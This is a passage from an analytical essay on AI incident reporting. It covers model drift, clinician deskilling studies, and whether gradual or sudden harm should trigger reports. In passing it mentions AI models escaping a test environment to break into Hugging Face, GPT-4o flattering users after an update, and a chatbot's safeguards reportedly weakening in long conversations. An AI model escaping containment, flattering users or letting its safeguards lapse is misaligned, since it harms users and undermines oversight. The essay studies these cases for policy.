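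The most concrete step is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to measure how AI devices perform in American hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes this project, which tracks performance across hospitals, from ECRI's existing network, where staff report problems with devices, now including AI, as they happen. Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the plan is to analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards, with hospital recruitment running until March 2027.

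None of this creates a new duty to report a decline. If the project works, a slowly failing model would show up as a falling line on a dashboard, possibly without anyone filing an incident report. That might be enough for the regulator to act, provided the hospitals with declining models take part.

### Isn't drift just maintenance?

Many engineers would object that drift is like wear on a car's brake pads, which owners fix without notifying the authorities. Kolla and colleagues recommend ordinary repairs: recalibrating the output for small, frequent shifts and retraining the model for large, lasting ones. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, and looking for the root cause before retraining. It also cites an earlier study in which Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. The combinations came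 from several fields, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many medical tools will degrade. If decline is anywhere near that common, a duty to report all of it would overwhelm regulators with notices about routine servicing.

The objection holds for small declines that somebody corrects. In the screening example, restoring the model to 90% every six months would cut the extra misses over two years from 30 to about 8. Reporting each half-point lost between restorations would add very little.

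But the comparison with a worn machine assumes that the person harmed by the wear can inspect the machine and decide when to repair it, as a homeowner can with a roof. A patient whose tumour the model missed didn't choose the model, can't see its sensitivity, and had no say in when the hospital last checked it. The hospital and the supplier control the maintenance, but most of the harm from skipping it falls on patients.

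Classifying drift as a maintenance issue also doesn't ensure that anyone does the maintenance. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, based on interviews, describes a lack of clear responsibility for monitoring hospital AI. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions have no sustainable way to monitor their models, so models may get worse unnoticed while still in use. Neither paper establishes how many hospitals have the problem.

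It makes sense to treat correction within agreed limits as maintenance and a decline beyond them as reportable. A hospital that restores its model every six months can record the work in its own log. But if a hospital discovers thirty extra missed cases after two years, it needs to call patients back, and other hospitals may be running the same model without having counted their own missed cases.

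## Is the gradual loss of users' skills a reportable incident?

In the hospital where doctors find less disease when their AI tool is off, the doctors have changed. The tool works as well as it did when the hospital bought it, so retraining the model would not fix the problem. Whether anyone should have to report this depends partly on how the doctors have changed, because people use the word "deskilling" for several different things.

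### Losing a skill, never learning it, and leaning on a tool

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of an existing skill after long disuse while AI does the work. A trainee who has used AI since their first day can't be deskilled in this sense, because they never had the skill. An experienced doctor may also rely on a tool and accept a wrong answer they could have caught, yet still perform as well as ever without it.

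Reliance on a tool is fairly easy to demonstrate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which faulty advice misled even physicians with training in AI. But these errors happened while the AI was giving advice, so they don't show that anyone had lost a skill.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a causal definition of deskilling. The definition compares the unaided decisions people make after using a tool repeatedly with the decisions they would have made if they had never had it. Suppose a junior doctor finds 70% of growths before getting a tool and 75% two years later with the tool off, but would have reached 85% if they had never had it. By this definition, the tool deskilled the doctor by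 ten percentage points, even though the doctor improved. The definition is useful for deciding whether the tool did damage, but it would be awkward on an incident form because the doctor never performed at the higher level.

### Detection without AI in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the detector arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The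 clinics were in a randomised trial that turned the detector on or off by date, so some examinations were still done without it after it was introduced.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in only 145. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

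The comparison between the two periods wasn't randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors might have detected growths less often simply because they were tired or hurried.

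The patients also differed between the two groups. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and Michigan Public (2025) reported one critic's suggestion that age differences might explain the drop in adenoma detection. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain, and points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which could affect how much they found.

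Some of the study's other results fit poorly with a genuine loss of skill, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. But advanced adenomas are rare, and a doctor could get worse at spotting small growths without missing many large ones.

Detection with the AI on was 25.3%, which was also lower than the doctors' original rate without it, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients could explain a fall both with and without the AI. So could a change in the doctors, since the detector can only mark growths that the doctor brings into the camera's view.

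Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma was missed, but a habit may be much quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

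### What happened when Norwegian doctors gave the tool up

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI detector, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those in the Polish study, which Mori also worked on.

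| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 doctors finished lower than they started, five finished higher, and two stayed about the same.

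The two studies could both be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that plans to withdraw its tool, but most hospitals will presumably keep theirs, so their doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the tool fails.

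The Norwegian result is also less decisive than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more with the detector than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The confidence interval for their change also includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI held steady over three years. But doctors can improve for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

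People often cite aviation as a precedent. Fortune (2025) mentions earlier evidence that aviation professionals relied too much on automation at the expense of safety, but over-reliance differs from lost ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats aviation as a template for what could happen in other work. The history of pilots' manual flying makes deskilling in medicine more plausible, but it can't establish how quickly a doctor would lose the ability to spot a polyp.

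### Skills that people never acquire

Randomised experiments provide firmer evidence, but mostly about people failing to learn new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers write code with a programming library that was new to them. The 52 participants were mostly junior, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

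Developers who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged below 40%, while those who used it to build their understanding, for example by asking for explanations, averaged at least 65%. The groups were small, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have scored better anyway. None of them lost a skill, because none knew the library beforehand.

The school mathematics trial also shows a failure to learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students. Their 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to the working paper, an ordinary chatbot improved students' performance by 48% while they had it, and a version designed to protect learning improved it by 127%. Once the tools were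 removed, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than students who had never had one. The safeguards in the other version largely prevented this. The trial compared students with each other rather than with their own earlier results, so it doesn't show that anyone forgot mathematics they had once known.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes closer to testing an existing skill. It describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 available for 12 problems, then lost it without warning for three more. They did worse on those three than people who had worked alone throughout. They were also less persistent, skipping more problems even though wrong answers carried no penalty. It is very unlikely that anyone forgot how fractions work over 12 problems. Some of the difference may also come from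 practice, since the other group had just done 12 problems unaided.

Studies in which people choose how much AI to use are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, but people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records had a stronger AI-related pattern tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite competitions. The study does not show a decline in skill, even over this long period.

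AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with an AI detector later performed colonoscopies better than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences between them could explain much of the result.

### Would anyone have to report it?

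Even if a hospital establishes that its doctors have lost ability, a tool that still performs as documented has had no incident or malfunction under the European Commission's draft guidance on the EU AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation leaves slightly more room to treat the loss as an incident, since someone could argue that the doctors' decline is an undesirable side effect of the device, or that the manufacturer gave inadequate information about it. The manufacturer would answer, probably correctly, that the definition is about side effects on patients.

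The loss of an ability is also not among the AI Act's four serious harms or on the OECD's list, although the OECD's list mentions labour rights. Budzyń and colleagues suggest extending the medical principle "do no harm" to physicians' capability, but this is an ethical proposal that the law has not adopted. The loss would therefore become reportable only once a patient was injured. An adenoma that a doctor misses may take many years to become a cancer, and another doctor may remove it first.

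Even a real decline would be difficult to find in one doctor's results. Each Polish doctor did an average of about 34 examinations without AI in the later period. A doctor would find adenomas in an average of 9.7 of them at the old detection rate, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and in 7.6 at the new rate, which is well within ordinary variation. The hospital would need about 800 examinations without AI from before the tool arrived and another 800 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall in one doctor. At 34 every three months, the second 800 would take nearly six years.

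The supplier is even less likely to notice, because it never observes the doctors without its tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem. Usage data cover many people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. A supplier could truthfully say it was unaware of any loss, and the reporting deadline would never start. The Polish researchers could see the fall only because the detector was repeatedly turned off during the trial. A hospital that uses its detector every day has no current results without it to compare with the old ones.

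Suppliers now have less excuse for being surprised by deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised caution about it in its 2019 guidelines, so the maker of a polyp detector would struggle to rely on the Commission's exclusion for unexpected user errors.

The OECD's definition avoids more of these obstacles than the others, because it doesn't require a malfunction, and a group of doctors who can no longer find disease reliably on their own could well count as a "circumstance". In the OECD's terms, their decline would be a hazard until it harmed a patient, and an incident after that. But the definition doesn't oblige anyone to report, and someone would still have to connect the patient's cancer with the doctor's lost skill. The AI Incident Database would probably classify the Polish study as an "issue" rather than an incident.

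### What incident trackers record about workers

Trackers can list harms that no law requires anyone to report, but they also seem to largely omit lost skill. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) examined the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which automatically groups news stories into incidents. Between January 2023 and August 2024, the monitor listed workers as affected in 600 incidents in the United States. Of the 721 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, Ledford classified 57, or about 8%, as concerning labour.

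Ledford sorted these 57 incidents using 33 labels, which include risks such as fatigue, physical harm, racial inequity and financial harm, but not deskilling. The database may have had such a case anyway, because Ledford searched for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death", which a story about fading skills might not contain, and left out harms that had not yet happened. But both trackers depend on news reports, and journalists are unlikely to report that a doctor found two fewer adenomas in three months.

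Future threats made up 35% of the incidents affecting workers in the OECD's monitor, compared with 25% of incidents overall. Among incidents affecting workers in healthcare, the share was 69%. A tracker can therefore contain many warnings about how AI may affect medical work without recording any change in doctors' skills.

AI researchers have also paid little attention to the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on deskilling. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. They suggest this is partly because such harm is less tangible than, say, a violent image, and harder to identify early on. Medical researchers publish elsewhere, so the count understates how much people have studied the problem, but it suggests that the people building these systems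 rarely study it.

### The price of a useful tool, or the loss of a backup?

There is a good case for not calling lost skill an incident. People have always stopped practising things that tools do for them, and they often learn something else instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people working with AI are often more capable than before, and that the record of earlier technologies is strong evidence against assuming that people end up worse off without the tool. Some recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described using ChatGPT to learn new skills, although the interviews also gave evidence of deskilling in how recruiters assess applicants.

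Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using a detector, 34% with it, and only 22% when it fails after they have come to depend on it. If the detector works 99% of the time, the overall rate is 0.99 × 34 + 0.01 × 22, or about 33.9%. It would have to be off more than half the time for patients as a group to be worse off. A hospital that refused the detector to protect its doctors' skills would find fewer adenomas.

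In the Polish figures, detection was below its starting level even with the AI on. But randomised trials have generally found that detectors help. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without.

The calculation leaves out cases where the tool is running but wrong. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes the worker as the fallback when AI fails, is unavailable or is given a case outside its domain. On this view, making people work without AI lowers the employer's output now but preserves a skill it may need later. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems as a safeguard. If a hospital counts on its doctors to catch the tool's mistakes, a decline in their ability to do so makes the tool less safe, even though the tool hasn't changed. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying for this reason, because the developers who used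 AI did worst at finding errors.

Workers also have their own reasons to keep their skills. One recruiter in *Resume-ing Control* was building up her ability to work without ChatGPT in case she lost access to her account. An employer may not mind if its workers depend on a tool it plans to keep paying for, but workers will take their weaker skills to their next job.

The case for reporting is strongest where someone still relies on people being able to work unaided. Few people would want a report that accountants have become worse at long division. But a hospital might plan for doctors to carry on without the detector if its computers fail, then learn that, unaided, they now find adenomas in a fifth fewer patients than they used to. The hospital would have discovered a hazard, and other hospitals with the same detector would benefit from hearing about it before their own systems failed. Catherine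 Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions cyberattacks as one way the AI could suddenly become unavailable.

A general duty to report lost skill would be premature while nobody knows whether the Polish result reflects a lasting loss, a change of habit or a different set of patients. Requiring hospitals to check for lost skill would be easier to justify. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists ways for employers to maintain skills, such as AI-free settings and having workers commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. If hospitals recorded how well doctors performed without the AI in these exercises, they could also see whether the doctors were getting worse.

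## How should harm be classed when its cause is gradual and its effect sudden?

Doctors who rely on an AI tool may gradually become less able to work without it, and a hospital that never checks for this may discover it only when the tool fails. If a patient is harmed that day, the harm happened within hours, but its cause developed over years. Courts and insurers have dealt with such losses in three ways.

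- Class by cause: if decay brought something down, the whole loss is gradual however abruptly it fell, as with Alphonso's retaining wall.
- Class by effect: if the final damage is abrupt, the loss is sudden whatever led up to it, as under Hartford's definition of a collapse.
- Split the loss: the thing that decayed is a gradual loss and the sound things it damages are a sudden one, as with the burst water heater and the rugs.

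A reporting regime that covers only sudden harm could use any of these rules to decide which harms must be reported.

| | Sudden effect | Gradual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cause | OpenAI's models escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face | A Dutch benefits system wrongly marks families as frauds, and their debts mount for years |
| Gradual cause | A doctor's unaided skill fades for years, then the tool fails and a patient dies | A screening model loses half a point of sensitivity a month, and missed cases accumulate |

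All three rules would require a report of the Hugging Face attack, and none would require one about the screening model. The rules give different results only when the cause is gradual and the effect sudden, or the reverse.

### The morning the tool fails

Suppose a hospital gives its emergency doctors an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on brain scans. Before it arrived, the doctors missed 5 bleeds in every 100. After three years with the tool they miss 15 in 100 when it is off, but nobody has noticed, because with the tool on they miss only 3. (The studies of doctors so far don't establish a loss of skill this large, so the figures are only an illustration.)

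| Bleeds missed per 100 | Tool on | Tool off |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with their old skill | 3 | 5 |
| Doctors after three years | 3 | 15 |

At 8 a.m. on 3 March, a network fault takes the tool down. At 9 a.m., a doctor clears a patient who has a bleed, and the patient dies that evening.

If the tool had been working, the patient would probably have lived, since 12 of the 15 misses (80%) would not have happened. But a doctor with the old skill would probably have saved the patient too, since 10 of the 15 misses (67%) would not have happened. Both figures assume that the tool and the old skill never cause a miss. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because most of these misses needed both the outage and the lost skill.

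Anyone who classes this death by its cause has to choose between the lost skill and the outage. In Alphonso the judge could discount the rain because the wall would have fallen without it. Here the lost skill would have done almost no harm while the tool was running, so the case for treating the outage as the cause is stronger than it was for the rain. But the outage would have done little harm if the doctors had kept their old skill. Neither answer is clearly wrong, and a hospital that would rather not file a report has a reason to choose the gradual cause, in which case the regulator never learns of the death.

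Classing by effect avoids that. The hospital reports the death within days and describes the network fault and the missed bleed. An investigator who reads the report will probably recommend a backup server. That is good advice, but whenever the backup also failed, the hospital's doctors would still miss three times as many bleeds as they used to.

Splitting the loss produces a report of the same death. Its one advantage is that dividing a loss requires asking what had decayed, just as an insurance adjuster who pays for the rugs has to look at the heater. The hospital might therefore consider the lost skill, but only after somebody had died, and it would set that skill aside as a gradual loss it did not have to report.

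### What the investigators found about Air France 447

The best-known real case of this kind is a plane crash that did not involve AI. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, described what happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

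Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, leaving two copilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly safely, and it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although no speed display had been wrong for much more than a minute.

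The BEA found that neither copilot had any in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. They had practised stalls early in their careers, at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. This training met the regulations, but the BEA found more generally that training practices at the time "limit the pilots' abilities to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills". These findings are narrower than the claim, for which the crash is often cited, that automation erodes pilots' skills.

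"Acquire or maintain" covers both skills that pilots lose and skills they never had, and the investigators did not try to separate them. They had no earlier measurement of how well these two pilots flew by hand at cruising altitude, so they could identify missing training but not a decline. The closest thing to evidence of a decline is an internal Air France safety report that the BEA cites. That report, which was about the airline's pilots rather than this crew, found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling abilities and described a notable loss of general aeronautical knowledge.

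Aviation has no suddenness test, so nobody had to decide whether the cause was the ice, which took seconds, or the training, which had been inadequate for years. The events before the crash are more relevant to the choice between the three rules. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely. The BEA studied reports and statements on seventeen such events and found that crews rarely turned to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Many also thought the stall warning did not fit the situation.

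The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had exchanged a great deal of information about icing and concluded that the problem was the probes. Air France fitted the first replacements to one of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash of Flight 447. Nobody had noticed from the same events that crews kept skipping the procedure meant to protect them when the probes failed. According to BEA, crews' reports did not always convey how serious an event had been, and the French authority had trouble sorting the many reports it received because their severity varied so much. Classing by effect can hide a gradual cause like this even in an industry that is unusually good at reporting. Each report was about a sudden loss of airspeed, and engineers addressed the probe failures rather than the skipped procedure.

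Inspections didn't fill the gap either. The authority carried out about 80 a year at Air France, which made some 350,000 flights, and crews knew how to behave when an inspector was on board.

A French court has since traced the crash to failures that began before the last four minutes. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The trade magazine Airways reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" and counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks that the companies should have dealt with sooner. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Airbus (2026) is appealing, and points out that the ruling contradicts both the prosecutors' submissions and the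 investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

### A death after months of conversation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming that its chatbot, ChatGPT, was responsible. OpenAI disputes their allegations.

In *First Amended Complaint*, Raine and Raine allege that their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by the following March. They say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. They also allege the last photograph he sent, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

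In its reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the teen's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that OpenAI published a post about people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis on the day Adam Raine's parents sued. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was describing the product in general and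 did not concede that this had happened to Raine.

The complaint also cites figures from OpenAI's own safety tests. GPT-4o, the model he used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that relied on the single-question test would have seen no sign of a problem.

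This sort of weakening is a kind of drift that affects one user at a time. The model does not change between the first message and the thousandth, but its input grows to include everything in between. If most conversations are short, the average performance that a provider tracks will barely change.

The complaint alleges both gradual and sudden causes. The gradual ones are the growing dependence and the lengthening conversations. The parents also blame two decisions by OpenAI. They allege that on 8 May 2024 it replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation, and that on 12 February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Under a rule that classes harm by its cause, whether anyone had to report the death would depend on which part of the complaint they believed, and nobody would have to report it if they accepted the gradual account.

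Under a rule that classes harm by its effect, the death is clearly sudden. But someone first has to connect it with the chatbot. The parents say they learned of the conversations only by searching their son's devices, and that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. A report limited to the last link in the causal chain would describe the final conversation and the photograph that scored 0%. An investigator could reasonably conclude from it that the image detector needed work, and might not look at the preceding seven months.

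Splitting the loss would again lead to a report of the death but not of what came before. If the complaint is right about the flags, a record of the escalation already existed in the company's own data, and no single message in it would have counted as a sudden harm. (It doesn't follow that a provider should send the authorities a notice every time one user's flags rise. That would expose a great many private conversations, including those of people who are in no danger.)

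The lawsuits may uncover more of the process than a report of one death would. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had joined 13 cases, including this one, in a single proceeding where the two sides can handle shared evidence. If safeguards did weaken in the same way for several users, lawyers comparing the conversations are well placed to find out. But this will take time. The judge now in charge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

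### When the cause has a date and the harm does not

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe severe financial burdens and many children taken into foster care. The government eventually resigned.

That algorithm went into use on a particular day, so the cause was sudden, at least in principle, even though the database's editors couldn't date it. A family also received the accusation on a particular day, but the debts and their effects on the household developed over years.

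Classing by cause works best here. The algorithm itself becomes the incident, and the agency would have to file one report as soon as it knew that the system was marking innocent people as frauds. An investigator would start with what all the families had in common, possibly before most of them had lost much. But the algorithm was only part of the cause. The agency could argue that its officials made the accusations, or that its practices had hardened over the years, and either argument would weaken the case for a report.

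Classing such harm by its effect works badly. Debt builds up month by month, so a regime that covers only sudden effects would miss it. Taking a child into care happens on a single day and might count, but the child protection workers who know about it may not know that an algorithm played a part in the family's troubles. The regulator could receive a hundred such reports without learning that they had a common source.

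Splitting the loss works slightly better, because each family's wrongful accusation counts as a sudden loss even though the debt that follows doesn't. But the regulator still receives one report per family. Paeth and colleagues point out the tension between treating the whole scandal as one event and treating the harm to each family as its own incident, and splitting the loss strongly favours the second.

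The same pattern can occur over a much shorter period. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's explanation, which Raine and Raine quote, was that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". (They use it as evidence about GPT-4o in general. The update came out later in the month in which their son died, so it can't have contributed to his death.)

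A model that flatters people does most of its damage slowly, if it does any. Someone with a bad business plan might hear every evening that it is brilliant, and quit a job after two months. No single evening stands out as the one when the harm occurred. Under a rule that classes harm by its effect, or one that splits the loss, there is no sudden injury and so no report. Under a rule that classes harm by its cause, the update that introduced the flattery is a sudden event with a release date, and OpenAI could report it before anyone was harmed. That report would also be the most useful, since other developers could learn from it which change in training had produced the flattery. But until the update harms someone it is only a hazard, and many regimes don't collect reports of hazards.

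### What each rule would report

| Case | Class by cause | Class by effect | Split the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed during an outage | The outage, or nothing if the lost skill counts as the cause | The death, within days | The death, but not the lost skill |
| Raine, as alleged | Nothing, if the long conversations count as the cause | The death, once someone connects it with the chatbot | The death, but not the months before it |
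| Dutch childcare benefits | The algorithm, once the agency knows it is at fault | Perhaps a child's removal, but not the debts | Each accusation and removal, but not the debts |
| GPT-4o update | The update, within days, if hazards count | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule that best handles the Dutch scandal and the GPT-4o update can also leave a death unreported when its cause is gradual. That is reason enough that it should not be the general test for incident reports. When a court refuses Christina Alphonso a deduction, there is still a public record of the wall, its cracks and the engineers' warnings, but there may be no record at all of a death that a company decides it doesn't have to report.

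Classing harm by its effect is safer because it always includes the worst outcomes, but it tends to leave out the process behind them, as happened with the seventeen airspeed events. Splitting the loss also includes those outcomes, and it makes the reporter at least name what had decayed. Neither rule lets a regulator learn of a decline before it causes sudden harm. A regime could combine them with the rule on causes and ask for a report if either the cause or the effect was sudden. That would cover every case in the table, but it would still miss the screening model and any loss of skill that no outage has yet exposed.

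### Is root-cause analysis enough?

A defender of the suddenness test can reasonably reply that a report only needs to record that something happened. Investigators can then work backwards from the injury to its cause, however long that took to develop, so nobody has to report a slow decline separately.

Air France 447 is strong evidence for this view. The BEA began with a four-minute event and worked back to the training rules, the design of the stall warning, the authority's inspections and the industry's handling of earlier reports. It made 41 recommendations, including regular practice in manual stall recovery at high altitude. Air France had already added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed in the summer of 2009, within months of the crash, which included practice in high-altitude flight and approaching a stall.

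But the investigators had advantages that most people studying an AI incident would lack. The crash was obvious, a public agency was responsible for explaining it, and the aircraft carried recorders. Even so, search teams took 23 months to recover the recorders from the ocean floor. Paeth and colleagues warn that an AI system's logs may not have captured enough, and that someone may have corrupted or destroyed them. In those cases, some facts about the incident cannot be recovered.

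A missing baseline is harder to make up for than a missing log, because investigators can't go back and measure past performance. The BEA could show from airline training records what training the copilots had not received, but not whether their manual flying had worsened over the previous five years, because nobody had measured it at the start.

The wait could also be long. Suppose the hospital with the brain-scan tool sees 200 patients with bleeds a year and the tool is down 1% of the time. About two of those patients arrive during an outage. At the doctors' new miss rate, the lost skill causes 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 extra misses a year, or one every five years. If 500 hospitals use the same tool and their doctors have declined as much, that comes to 100 extra misses a year. But each hospital sees only one case every five years, and its root-cause analysis could easily stop at the network outage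 without identifying the lost skill.

The hospital could instead test its doctors without the tool on 100 stored scans with known bleeds, mixed in with normal ones. They would have missed about 5 bleeds, give or take 2, with their old skill, and would now miss about 15. The test takes a few hours and needs no outage, but the comparison works only if somebody recorded the doctors' miss rate before the tool arrived.

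## Does a test built to allocate losses suit a system built to learn from them?

Suppose the hospital runs that test and discovers how far its doctors' skills have declined. Under a rule that covers only sudden harm, it has nothing to report, although hundreds of other hospitals with the same tool would want to know. A tax court that excludes rust decides only who pays for it, but a reporting rule that excludes slow harm also limits what regulators and other hospitals can learn. Still, there are practical reasons to prefer sudden events, most of them from people who run or study reporting systems.

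### Why keep the test?

One reason is the volume of reports. Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold for reporting is too low, reports of doubtful value can overwhelm the system. Large numbers can be manageable, since NASA's aviation scheme has received roughly 40,000 reports a year on average. But many reports of slow harm could be false alarms. If a stable screening model causes one false alarm every two years, as in the earlier example, 10,000 such models would generate 5,000 reports a year about declines that never happened. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to check such alerts, which takes more of their time as monitoring grows. The European Commission had a similar worry when it narrowed the fundamental-rights category.

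Requiring harm to be sudden is a poor way to limit the number of reports, though. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image appeared at a definite moment, so a regime that required one report per sudden event could have received about 160,000 reports in a day at that rate, when a single report on the whole episode would have been far more useful.

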